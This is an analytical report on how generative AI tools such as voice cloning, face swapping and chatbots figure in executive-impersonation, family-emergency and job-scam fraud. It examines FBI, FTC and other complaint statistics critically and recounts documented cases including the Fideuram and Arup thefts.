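# Generative AI in impersonation and employment fraud: the evidence, and which defenses hold up

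## The frauds, the AI tools and the kinds of evidence

Impersonation fraud is theft by posing as someone the victim trusts. In a typical case, a clerk in a company's accounts department gets an email in the finance director's name about a confidential purchase. Ten minutes later, a caller who sounds like the director asks the clerk to transfer money to a new supplier before the banks close. The clerk makes the transfer, which the director knew nothing about, and by the next morning the money has passed through two more accounts.

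Security researchers call this method social engineering, which means deceiving a person into handing over money, access or information without breaking into a system. The loss counts as authorised payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into making the transfer. In recent years, software has become able to write the email and speak in the director's voice. A language model is an AI system that writes and converses in ordinary language. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that imitates a real person, so a cloned voice is one kind of deepfake.

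### Four frauds

The clerk's case is an example of executive impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as a company's leader, or as a lawyer or partner acting for that leader, to get staff to pay or grant access. Many such frauds appear in official figures as business email compromise, the FBI's category for fraud that redirects or triggers company payments through hacked, spoofed or imitated business communication. The two categories only partly overlap. A forged invoice in a real supplier's name, with the bank details changed, is business email compromise even though it doesn't involve impersonating an executive. Posing as the chief executive to get a password from the help desk is executive impersonation, but there may be no payment to count.

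The family-emergency call targets households. The caller poses as a child or grandchild in sudden trouble, or as the lawyer or police officer dealing with it, and claims to need money at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, mentions documented incidents in which executives authorised transfers of millions, and others in which ordinary people sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one.

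Two more frauds involve hiring. A fake recruiter poses as an employer or recruiter to take a job seeker's money, data or computer access. In one version, the task scam, the fraudster offers a fake online job, shows the worker invented earnings, and then asks the worker to pay to continue. A fake applicant deceives an employer by seeking or getting a job under a false or stolen identity. The applicant may do the work and collect the salary, or may want the logins that come with the job.

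### Five stages, and where AI enters

All four frauds go through roughly the same stages: finding targets, first contact, building trust, the request, and moving the money. The task scam shows them most clearly, because Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026), in *Anansi*, built a system that answered job-scam messages as a victim would and recorded what followed. The scammer texts a stranger, claims to have found their CV on a job site and offers $250 to $500 a day for light remote work. Someone posing as a personnel officer asks about the victim's background, then hands the victim over to a "trainer" on a messaging app. The victim completes 20 to 40 product reviews on a website while "earnings" build up on a dashboard. Withdrawing them requires a deposit in cryptocurrency. Small deposits come back with a profit, so the next ones ($100, then $300, then $800 or more) look safe. After a final large payment,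 the scammer disappears.

Other accounts divide the sequence differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on accounts the company has closed, lists three steps: the "ping" (cold outreach), the "zing" (enthusiasm or panic) and the "sting" (taking the money or information). Citi's *AI Deepfake* (2026), a guide for the bank's corporate clients, lists five and makes the deepfake call a separate stage. Five plain stages are more useful here because AI is used much more in some than in others.

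Finding targets needs little AI. According to Citi, attackers in executive frauds use social media and other public sources to pick out staff, map the organisation and collect recordings of the executive's voice and face. A language model can help them read this material faster. Task scammers may not select targets at all. Pitumpe and Rahmati used their own numbers to reply to messages that scammers had sent to other people, and the scammers carried on as though they had messaged those numbers first.

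Scammers use language models mostly for first contact and building trust, which require many plausible messages. The best inside evidence comes from a related crime, romance baiting, in which a false friend or lover steers the victim towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people from inside the compounds that run these scams. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and building trust. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used a chatbot daily, mainly to polish the tone of messages, translate them and draft replies. Scammers also used face-swapped video in brief calls to "prove" that the persona was real.

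People, by contrast, still made the request. Insiders said senior staff took over once the victim trusted the persona, because the request phase is short and a mistake wastes weeks of work. This pattern applies to the four frauds to different degrees. Pitumpe and Rahmati class job scams as a subset of the same long-running type of fraud, so task scams probably divide the labour in a similar way. In executive impersonation, building trust and making the request together take only an hour or a day, and a cloned voice may make the request itself. The interviews also ended in 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

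AI plays the smallest part in moving the money. Fraudsters need bank accounts in other people's names, or cryptocurrency wallets, and someone to empty them quickly. As a defence, a control on the payment works the same way whether a person or a program wrote the message. So does a callback, in which the recipient ends the contact and reaches the supposed sender through a number or channel already on file.

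### How the tools work

A language model writes by continuing text. Simon King, a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh, explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) that the user supplies some text as context, and the model repeatedly generates a next word (or a similar unit) and adds it to the context. If the context includes the name, job and current project of a message's recipient, the message is likely to mention them, but nothing in the process checks whether what it says is true. Spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one recipient, therefore takes hardly more effort than sending one message to everybody.

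King thinks the term "voice cloning" probably comes from a project, published in 2012, that made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. In current systems, developers first train a speech generator on recordings of many people, around 50,000 hours in one system that King examines. To imitate one person, a second program, the speaker encoder, reduces a short recording to a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the voice. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026), the list has 192 numbers. The generator then receives the list along with the words to speak, and the list steers its output towards that voice. The generator itself doesn't change, so nobody has to train it on that person's voice.

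The list holds much less information than a compressed copy of the voice would. King points out that it could not rebuild a speaker's identity alone, and that it works only because the generator can already produce that voice or a similar one. Current encoders also miss things like accent, although they capture the physical character of a voice. Some systems therefore give the generator the recording itself, which it continues much as a language model continues text. This carries over rhythm and even the acoustics of the original room, but a well-known system of this type, working from three-second samples, could not reproduce Scottish accents.

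Three seconds is also the figure usually given for how much audio voice cloning needs. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on detecting partly faked speech, gives that figure, and King describes a three-second sample as typical of current research. It is better read as a minimum, because longer samples produce closer likenesses. *RSE-TTS* (2026) cloned 30 speakers from samples of different lengths and used a speaker-recognition program to score each clone's likeness to a real recording. The average score rose from 0.378 with about 3 seconds of audio to 0.448 with 6, 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24. (Every version also used a second voice description taken from the full 24 seconds, which helped the shorter samples.) *Alania-2* (2026), a paper on a Turkish system, found a rise from 0.56 with 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but the system's speech degraded badly with longer samples.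 Its developers accept samples from 3 seconds up but recommend 20 to 30.

Human listeners' ratings improve less as samples get longer. In the tests in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), ratings of likeness rose from 3.87 for a 2-second sample to 4.02 for 6 seconds and 4.03 for 8. Scores from different tests aren't comparable, so only the trend within each test is useful. A few seconds, the length of a voicemail greeting, is enough for a recognisable attempt, and half a minute of a conference talk gets close to the best these systems can do. Methods that retrain the generator on the person now need minutes of speech rather than hours, according to *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026). These results don't show whether a parent would mistake the clone for their child over a bad phone line.

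Live voice conversion starts from a person talking instead of from text. The software extracts the content of the caller's speech, roughly the sequence of sounds, and speaks it again in the target's voice. King lists systems with delays of 24, 50 and 71 milliseconds, short enough for ordinary conversation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expose Your Disguise*, argue that conversion is the tool for live fraud because it keeps the caller's rhythm and emotion, whereas speech made from text is delayed and sounds flatter.

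The argument about delay is weaker than it was. *Alania-2* produces its first sound in 83 to 114 milliseconds, so the main delay is now in producing the words, and a language model can write faster than a fraudster can type. The argument about expression is stronger, though it depends on the caller. Live voice-conversion software cannot wait for the end of a sentence, so it copies the caller's timing and makes only simple changes to the pitch. A caller who talks nothing like the finance director will have the director's voice but keep their own delivery.

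Real-time face-swapping does something similar for video. The software puts the identity from a picture of one person onto moving footage of another, keeping the second person's expression, head position and gaze along with the lighting and background. In a fraud, the moving footage would be the fraudster's own camera feed. Face reenactment, a related technique, transfers one person's expressions to another person's face. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a face-swapping system that runs at 20 frames a second on a single graphics card and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes. It reduces computation mainly by generating only the region around the face and taking the rest from the original footage. The paper evaluates the system on cinematic footage, so results on a compressed video call could differ.

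The viewer of such a call therefore sees a real person moving, blinking and reacting in a real room, with only the face replaced. Face swapping doesn't change the sound, so a convincing live call also needs voice conversion, synchronized with the video.

### What came before

None of the four frauds needed these tools to get started. Email originally let senders put any name they liked in the "From" line, and a caller could always blame a strange voice on tears or a poor connection. Long before these tools, tape editors could splice a person's words into a new order, and by the late 1990s commercial speech systems built sentences by joining snippets of recorded speech. King estimates that this method needed tens of hours of recordings from one speaker, which ruled it out for imitating a stranger. Research on converting one voice into another goes back to the 1980s.

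Fraudsters also tend to use the newer tools in old routines. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work faster and less error-prone. Knowing that a fraud involved AI therefore doesn't tell us whether it succeeded because of AI. Much of the disagreement about the scale of the problem comes from this uncertainty, and different kinds of evidence address different parts of it.

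### Five kinds of evidence

Complaint statistics are best at showing how much victims report losing, and to which frauds. The main American source is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which has collected reports from the public for a quarter of a century and lists business email compromise and employment fraud as separate categories. IC3 tracks AI through AI-tagged complaints, in which the person reporting mentioned AI, so the count depends on what victims notice. It misses cloned voices that victims never suspected and may include calls in which a victim mistook a bad phone line for a clone.

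Individual cases show that a fraud can happen and how it unfolded, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a method works. Case counts are harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that databases built from news reports catch only a fraction of the harm and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A rising count can reflect changes in how readily people report, how widely they use AI, and how often that use does harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that embarrassment keeps victims quiet, both individuals and institutions.

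The best evidence of what scammers do with AI today is the traces they leave in real messages and accounts. Pitumpe and Rahmati collected 29,209 messages from 7,028 scammer phone numbers in ten months. They took 6,874 of those numbers from public reporting sites, so the sample leans towards scams that somebody had already recognised. AI companies can see the accounts in which scammers draft their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) claims that this gives such companies a "unique vantage point", but concedes that OpenAI is one company among many. Neither source gives the base rate, which is the share of all cases checked that are what the checker is looking for. For a bank screening its calls, that would be the share of callers using a cloned voice.

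Cost theory predicts which frauds will grow when AI makes one step cheaper. It can cover frauds nobody has measured yet, but the accuracy of its predictions depends on its assumptions about what limits scammers now.

Experiments are the best way to find out whether AI makes a deception more effective, because researchers can send messages written by a person to one group and messages written by a model to a similar group, then compare the results. The usual measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a phishing message. Clicking a link is only an early step toward sending money, and experiments cannot ethically go on to take the money.

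## Complaint and loss statistics

IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, began counting complaints that mention AI in 2025. It received 1,008,597 complaints that year, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 22,364 of those complaints (about 2%) mentioned AI. They accounted for $893 million in reported losses, about 4% of the total.

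Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of that money, or 71%, and has no obvious connection with posing as an executive, a relative or an employer. The categories closest to the four frauds account for much less.

| Category (2025) | AI-tagged complaints | All complaints | Share | AI-tagged losses | All losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | 0.5% | $30.3m | $3.05bn | 1.0% |
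| Employment | 691 | 24,688 | 2.8% | $12.6m | $363m | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 32,424 | 0.8% | $7.1m | $798m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 23,159 | 2.7% | $19.0m | $929m | 2.0% |
| Investment | 4,356 | 72,984 | 6.0% | $632m | $8.65bn | 7.3% |
| Everything reported to IC3 | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% | $893m | $20.9bn | 4.3% |

The average reported loss in the 135 AI-tagged complaints of business email compromise was $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the category as a whole. This is weak evidence that AI makes the fraud more profitable, because with so few complaints a single theft of about $14 million would produce the whole difference, and the FBI gives no medians.

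Family-emergency calls, which the FBI calls distress scams, fall under confidence and romance fraud. The FBI puts the losses at over $5 million but does not make clear whether that covers all such calls or only those in which the victim mentioned AI. The sum is small either way, though some families may report to local police and not to IC3.

The shares in the table are rough because many complaints are missing from the category counts. The FBI assigns each complaint one crime type and allows the AI tag only after someone has chosen a type, so the AI-tagged complaints in all the categories should add up to 22,364. They add up to 13,496, with losses of $799 million. The 26 categories in the full complaint table also cover only about 768,000 of the million complaints, though they include 97% of the losses. The FBI doesn't explain the gap, which is 40% for AI-tagged complaints and 24% for complaints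 in general. Probably many complaints never get a crime type, and most of those involve little or no money.

### How the tag works

Under the FBI's definition, the tag means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". The definition does not require anyone to examine the email or the recording.

The tag therefore misses every fraud in which the victim had no reason to think of AI. An email that a chatbot has translated and polished just looks well written, and the scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed mainly used AI to translate and polish text. Even a victim who later learns that a familiar voice on the phone was fake may assume a good mimic was responsible. The tag may also partly measure how readily people think of AI. Complainants aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone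 else. Fraudsters may use AI less against older people, but it's at least as likely that older people suspect it less.

The tag can also overcount. Some victims wrongly guess that AI was used, but a bigger problem may be that fraudsters often claim to be selling AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it has sued companies for exaggerating what their AI products could earn for customers. Someone who loses their savings to a fake "AI trading" platform will mention AI in the complaint, so by the FBI's definition it gets the tag, even if the fraudsters used no AI. Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-tagged losses, so such complaints could account for a large part of the headline figure, but the FBI's tables don't separate them out.

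The FBI thinks the undercount is the main problem. It concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, because AI-tagged investment losses were $632 million while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from those two numbers, since the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters had used no AI. Losses to AI-assisted fraud could therefore be higher or lower than the $893 million.

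The FBI reports $12.6 million in losses from AI-involved employment scams, but this figure provides almost no information about fake job applicants. The FBI's discussion of AI describes applicants who use spoofed or possibly deepfaked voices in online interviews, where the lips don't match the speech or a cough on the audio has no counterpart on screen. It adds that these cases involve little direct loss, because the applicant usually wants access to the company's network. It gives the loss total in the next sentence, but those losses must come mostly from a different fraud. The FBI defines employment fraud as a case in which a person believes they are legitimately employed and loses money or launders it. That definition covers victims of fake recruiters or task scams, but not an employer who has unknowingly hired an impostor. Elsewhere in the same report, the FBI mentions "dozens" of companies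 that complained to IC3 about North Korean IT workers, but it does so under the heading of data breaches.

### Did losses rise where AI should help?

There are no earlier figures for AI-tagged fraud, so nobody can plot it over time. But the FBI has three years of figures for each type of fraud, which allow a cruder test of whether the types AI should make easier have grown in a way that other causes can't explain.

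| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise: losses | $2.95bn | $2.77bn | $3.05bn |
| Complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Average loss | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |
| Employment: losses | $70m | $264m | $363m |
| Complaints | 15,443 | 20,044 | 24,688 |
| Average loss | $4,500 | $13,200 | $14,700 |
| Government impersonation: losses | $394m | $406m | $798m |
| Complaints | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 |
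| Average loss | $27,800 | $23,400 | $24,600 |

An AI effect ought to be easiest to find in business email compromise, because the fraud depends on writing convincingly as somebody else, the sums are large enough to justify extra effort, and language models were available throughout the period. Yet losses were only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023, while all losses reported to IC3 rose by 67%. The average loss fell each year. AI may still have helped the fraudsters, with tighter payment checks at companies offsetting the effect. The category also includes forged invoices sent from hacked mailboxes, where the fraudster can copy a real supplier's messages and needs little skill at imitation. Still, these figures are evidence against the claim that cloned executives have already transformed corporate fraud.

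Losses to employment fraud rose fivefold in two years, and most of the increase came from complaints involving cryptocurrency. Those complaints account for $288 million of the $363 million lost in 2025. The remaining $75 million or so is roughly what the whole category lost in 2023. The FBI doesn't give the cryptocurrency share for 2023, but even if every dollar lost that year went through cryptocurrency, which is very unlikely, cryptocurrency-linked complaints would still account for about three quarters of the increase. AI-tagged losses, at $12.6 million, could account for 4% of it.

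Task scams, which take deposits in cryptocurrency, explain why the average loss tripled between 2023 and 2024. A fake recruiter who charges for a background check takes one payment, while a task scammer goes back for larger and larger ones. This doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, since a scammer may use a chatbot to recruit the victim and a cryptocurrency wallet to collect. But AI's contribution, unlike the payment method and the design of the scam, isn't visible in the complaints.

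Government impersonation had the most dramatic single year, with losses nearly doubling between 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of the rise came from the number of complaints, since the average loss hardly moved. Here there is a second count to compare. The FTC recorded losses to government impersonators of $789 million in 2024 and about $920 million in 2025, a rise of 17%. Had the fraud itself doubled, the FTC's total should have risen by much more. (The FBI is one of the contributors to the FTC's database, so the two series overlap and nobody should add them together.)

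Reports to the FTC about government impostors rose faster, by 40%, which the FTC (2026) attributed partly to text messages demanding payment of overdue road tolls. Scammers can send these messages without AI, since one template works for millions of recipients. Some of the rise also came from better data collection. The FTC's database gained 70 data sources in 2025, including courts and toll authorities, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). By that autumn, it had 44 sources for toll scams alone, covering 34 states, according to *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). Complaints that drivers make to toll agencies now appear in national figures that would previously have missed them.

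Comparing categories gives no more support for an AI effect. Tech-support fraud grew by 131% between 2023 and 2025 and government impersonation by 102%, yet AI-tagged complaints account for only about 0.9% of losses in each. Investment fraud, where the AI share of losses is 7.3%, grew by 89%. If victims' mentions of AI were a fair guide to where AI was driving growth, we would expect investment fraud to have grown faster than the other two. The tag is probably a poor guide to AI's role, so it is weak evidence for or against an AI effect.

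Changes in reporting affect all of these trends. Journalists have repeated that job-scam reports to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American non-profit organisation that collects scam reports from the public, doubled in 2025. This is true, but all scam reports to the BBB rose by 80%, from 81,000 to 146,000, according to Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*. Employment scams went from 14.4% to 15.8% of the total, according to the BBB's *Crypto/investment, employment scams top list of 2025 riskiest scams*. If their share had stayed the same, reports of them would still have risen by 80%, so around four fifths of the increase comes from the overall growth in scam reports. The BBB also found that people were less likely to lose money when targeted, and lost less, as one would expect if more people were reporting scams that had failed. Consumer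 watchdogs think victims are more willing to admit their losses than they used to be, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by more than a third. A change in how people file complaints or how analysts sort them seems a much more likely cause than a change in criminals' behaviour, and similar changes could explain smaller movements elsewhere.

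Together, these series don't show an AI effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one. If AI had raised employment fraud losses by a fifth, the increase would be indistinguishable from the effects of cryptocurrency, task scams and changes in reporting.

### Job scams at the FTC and in Australia

Reported losses to job scams were $90 million in 2020, $131 million in 2021, $179 million in 2022 and $286 million in 2023, according to the FTC's *Paying to get paid* (2024). The FTC first put 2024 losses at $501 million and later at over $513 million, from more than 105,000 reports. Reported losses doubled between 2020 and 2022, although OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of 2022. Growth then sped up, from 37% in 2022 to 60% in 2023 and 75% in 2024, based on the $501 million figure.

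The acceleration could be a sign of AI, but it also coincides with the arrival of task scams. The FTC had no reports of these in 2020, about 5,000 in 2023 and about 20,000 in the first half of 2024, when they made up nearly 40% of all job-scam reports. These figures are estimates based on a random sample of 500 reports that FTC staff read and classified. PYMNTS's *FTC Warns of ‘Massive Jump’ in Online Job Scams* reported that cryptocurrency losses to job scams reached $41 million in those six months, nearly twice the figure for all of 2023. AI may well have helped task scams spread, since they depend on conversation with large numbers of strangers at little expense, but complaint data can't show whether it did.

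In the first half of 2025, reports of job scams were 19% higher than a year earlier and losses were almost $300 million, according to Merritt (2025), in *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*. Those losses were about a third higher than the $223 million lost in the first half of 2024, but barely higher than the losses in the second half of 2024, which were near $290 million. Reports then jumped to 60% above the previous year's level in the third quarter, according to the trade site Recruiting News Network. For the fourth quarter, the television station KJRH gave FTC figures of 25,002 reports and $150.4 million in losses, with a median loss of $2,000. Those figures cover a wider category that includes business opportunities, so losses to job scams alone were lower, and no higher than the quarterly average for the first half. On this evidence, job-scam losses stayed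 high but stopped accelerating in 2025, while AI systems kept improving.

Other explanations for the growth include slow hiring and an unemployment rate of 4.3%, which KJRH's report cites, and the popularity of remote work, which the BBB cites, according to ConsumerAffairs. Both are plausible, since people who expect to work from home may not find it odd that they never meet their employer, and someone who has sent out 200 applications may not remember which companies they applied to. But neither KJRH nor the BBB offers a test of its explanation, and remote work was already common in 2021, when losses were a quarter of what they were three years later.

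Australia is an example of how official action can affect complaint counts. Reports of job scams to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, rose by 102.4% in 2025. The National Anti-Scam Centre had set up a short-term taskforce on job scams, which HR Leader, a trade publication, lists among the reasons for the spike. Reports peaked in June and fell through to December, according to HCAMag's *Job and employment scams doubled in 2025*. Publicity and enforcement could produce that pattern, but a steady increase in scammers' use of AI would not. Reported losses where contact was online came to just over $19 million, a small fraction of the American figure.

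### From $893 million to $6.3 billion

Complaints cover only part of the fraud that happens. The FTC cites 2021 research in which 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. It estimates that fraud could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, when they reported a little over $12 billion. Complaint figures clearly need some correction for underreporting, but a general correction is unreliable when applied to a figure as weak as the one for complaints tagged as involving AI.

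In August 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that AI-enabled fraud had cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group started from IC3's data and appears to have multiplied reported losses by about 7.1. Its AI-enabled fraud estimate is 7.1 times the FBI's $893 million, and the ratio is the same for its estimates of cryptocurrency losses and of all online scam losses, which it put at $148.2 billion. The ratio was about the same a year earlier, when reported losses were $16.6 billion and the group's estimate was $119 billion (*The Scam Economy*, 2026).

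The $6.3 billion estimate is the $893 million in losses from FBI complaints that mention AI, multiplied by a constant for unreported crime. The constant accounts for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without realising that AI was involved, or who mentioned AI because the fraudster was selling it. Using one multiplier for every kind of fraud also assumes that victims stay silent equally often whether they lost $200 or $200,000, which seems unlikely. The estimate is a useful reminder that reported losses are incomplete, but it contains no new information about AI, so it is no better a measure of AI fraud than the $893 million.

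Figures from security vendors are harder to check because they often have no traceable source. *Job scams are getting more sophisticated, and they’re costing Americans millions* (Munis, 2026), a Fortune article, repeats two of them. An adviser at the security company KnowBe4 told Munis that more than 80% of phishing attempts use AI, and the article cites the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis for the claim that AI-enabled scams are 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones. It gives no method for either figure. Even if the profit figure is accurate, AI may not explain the difference, since large, well-organised scam operations may have adopted AI first and may already have been earning more. Victims mentioned AI in 803 (0.4%) of the 191,561 phishing complaints that IC3 received in 2025. The true share of phishing that uses AI could be almost anywhere between that and the vendor's 80%.

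## Cases of cloned voices and impersonated executives

Court papers and news reports can show how a fraud unfolded and who noticed it, details that complaint totals leave out, but they cover only a few cases. In the autumn of 2026 they covered two very large ones, a theft from an Italian bank and an American indictment of three men.

### The Fideuram transfers

Fideuram is the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. On 23 February 2026 Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from a number he didn't know, in the name of Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) recounts what happened next, based on a seizure decree of the Milan court. The message's familiar tone and the things it mentioned overcame Molesini's doubts about the number. The impersonator wrote that the group was about to buy a foreign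 bank, and that the money had to go through Fideuram in secret because a leak would ruin the deal.

A second impostor then contacted Molesini, posing as Paolo Nastasi, a real lawyer at the international firm A&O Shearman. Molesini knows Nastasi personally and thought he recognised the voice on the phone, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The impostor asked for a signed confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney that seemed to come from Intesa's leadership, along with eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

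The fraudsters also sent a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, who would have to make the payments. Posing as the chief executive, they told him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent, confidential transfers. When the real Molesini asked for them, the request seemed to confirm the message.

The first transfer, €4.98 million, left the same day for a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI. Six more went to other Portuguese companies on 24 February, and four, worth €42.565 million together, went to a Bank of China account in Hong Kong on 25 February. The total was €95.18 million. That day Banco BPI told Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious, and Fideuram's own checks then exposed the fraud. (The sources quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) give Fideuram the credit for spotting the irregularities.)

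News reports agree on how much left the bank but not on how much came back.

| Account | Recovered or frozen | Still missing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, from unnamed sources | about €53m | about €36m | €89m |
| il Giornale | €59m | €36m | €95m |
| Milan decree, as told by Williams | €55.7m | about €39.5m | €95.2m |

The Reuters figures fall €6 million short of the amount stolen. The €53 million Reuters gives is probably the sum of two rounded amounts also reported in il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026), just over €40 million blocked in China and €13 million frozen in Portugal. Il Giornale's own €59 million looks like €95 million minus the missing €36 million. The decree's figures are the most reliable because they are based on individual payments. They show €42.565 million returned from Hong Kong and €13.1 million frozen at Banco BPI, which leaves about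 €39.5 million missing, the same sum given in La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*. The lower figure of €36 million might reflect money found after a judge signed the decree in May, though none of these reports describes any. The frozen money had not yet been returned, so on the decree's figures Fideuram had recovered 45% of what it lost.

The speed of the warning seems to have mattered a great deal. The Hong Kong payments went out on the day Banco BPI raised the alarm, and all of that money came back. Of the €52.6 million that went to Portuguese companies on the previous two days, only a quarter was left to freeze. Investigators think the rest moved quickly through foreign accounts and payment companies to cryptocurrency platforms.

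The evidence that software produced the lawyer's voice is much weaker than the evidence about the payments. Reuters attributes the claim to unnamed sources, and Il Post attributes it to a reconstruction by *Corriere della Sera*, the newspaper that broke the story. Neither mentions a recording or a technical analysis. Molesini believed he recognized the voice, which is consistent with a clone. But he was expecting a lawyer to call about a secret deal, and people often mistake a stranger's voice for one they expect to hear.

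The decree identifies one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli. Investigators traced at least $4,260 in cryptocurrency to an online casino account in his name, but have not yet established whether he controlled it. A man of the same name was sentenced to 43 months in the United States in 2018 for his part in a ring whose members posed as executives and persuaded employees to pay for "secret" takeovers. Williams says the earlier conviction proves nothing about Fideuram. It does show that fraudsters were using the takeover story before voice cloning was practical for them.

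The theft stayed out of the news for seven months. Molesini, who is not under investigation, resigned in March, citing personal reasons. A day after the story broke, il Giornale reported that Milan prosecutors had two more voice-cloning cases on file. In one, a bank manager authorised about €24 million of payments in May. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million. La Stampa names the two banks as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. Banca Ifis recovered part of its money in Barcelona, and the cooperative bank recovered part of its money in Croatia. Prosecutors have not linked the three cases.

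### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, accusing them of stealing about $129 million between 2024 and 2026. No court has tested the allegations. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain between June and September, and American extradition requests were pending when the charges became public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

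The prosecutors' press release is easy to miss because it uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026 that an executive order had directed federal agencies to adopt the new term. Anyone searching American government sites for AI fraud cases now has to try both terms.

According to the indictment, the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the alleged steps. An employee received an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction, then a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The fake executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, played by another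 member of the group. The "lawyer" gave instructions for large payments to accounts around the world, and the group converted the money into cryptocurrency.

Part of this was low-tech. Prosecutors say that Soall mostly played British lawyers and worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". They also say that the group imitated the voices or images of real lawyers. But an accounts clerk who has never spoken to the company's outside counsel can't tell whether the caller sounds like the real lawyer, so a confident manner and a good script may be enough. A clone would have been much more useful at Fideuram, where the victim knew the lawyer.

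The known victims include hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island, a British financial technology company, a Massachusetts mutual fund company and a Florida pet food company. They have little in common except an accounts department that can send large payments. Most of the thousands of targets presumably did not pay, but the news reports don't give the number that did.

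### Arup, a false minister and other cases

The best-known case still involves Arup, a British engineering company. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message in the name of the company's chief financial officer about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing until a video conference in which the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to be present. Hong Kong police said that every other participant was fake, and that the fraudsters had probably prepared the footage in advance from public videos. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about $25 million) and discovered the fraud after checking with head office. Police described the case that February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Il Post's brief summary wrongly calls the victim a financial institution.

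If the police account is right, the Arup call was closer to a prerecorded video than to a live conversation with a face-swapped impostor. The employee mostly watched and listened, and the instructions arrived afterwards by message.

In early February 2025, several of Italy's richest business families received calls from people claiming to represent Guido Crosetto, the defence minister. The callers wanted money to free journalists they said had been kidnapped in the Middle East, but the journalists did not exist. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter, heard what sounded like the minister's voice and made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. Crosetto made the scheme public after acquaintances asked him about the calls, and the authorities traced and blocked Moratti's money. ANSA's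 *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025) reported that investigators then interviewed everyone who had spoken to the people posing as the minister, a general or members of staff.

This closely resembled a fraud from 2015 and 2016, in which a gang posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy people for secret ransom payments for hostages in the Middle East. One member wore a silicone mask of the minister on video calls. Without using AI, the gang took more than €50 million, over fifty times what Moratti sent.

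In a Swiss case from January 2026, police in the canton of Schwyz reported that a businessman had sent several million francs abroad after phone calls in what sounded like the voice of a business partner he knew. They said the callers had used AI to imitate the partner's voice.

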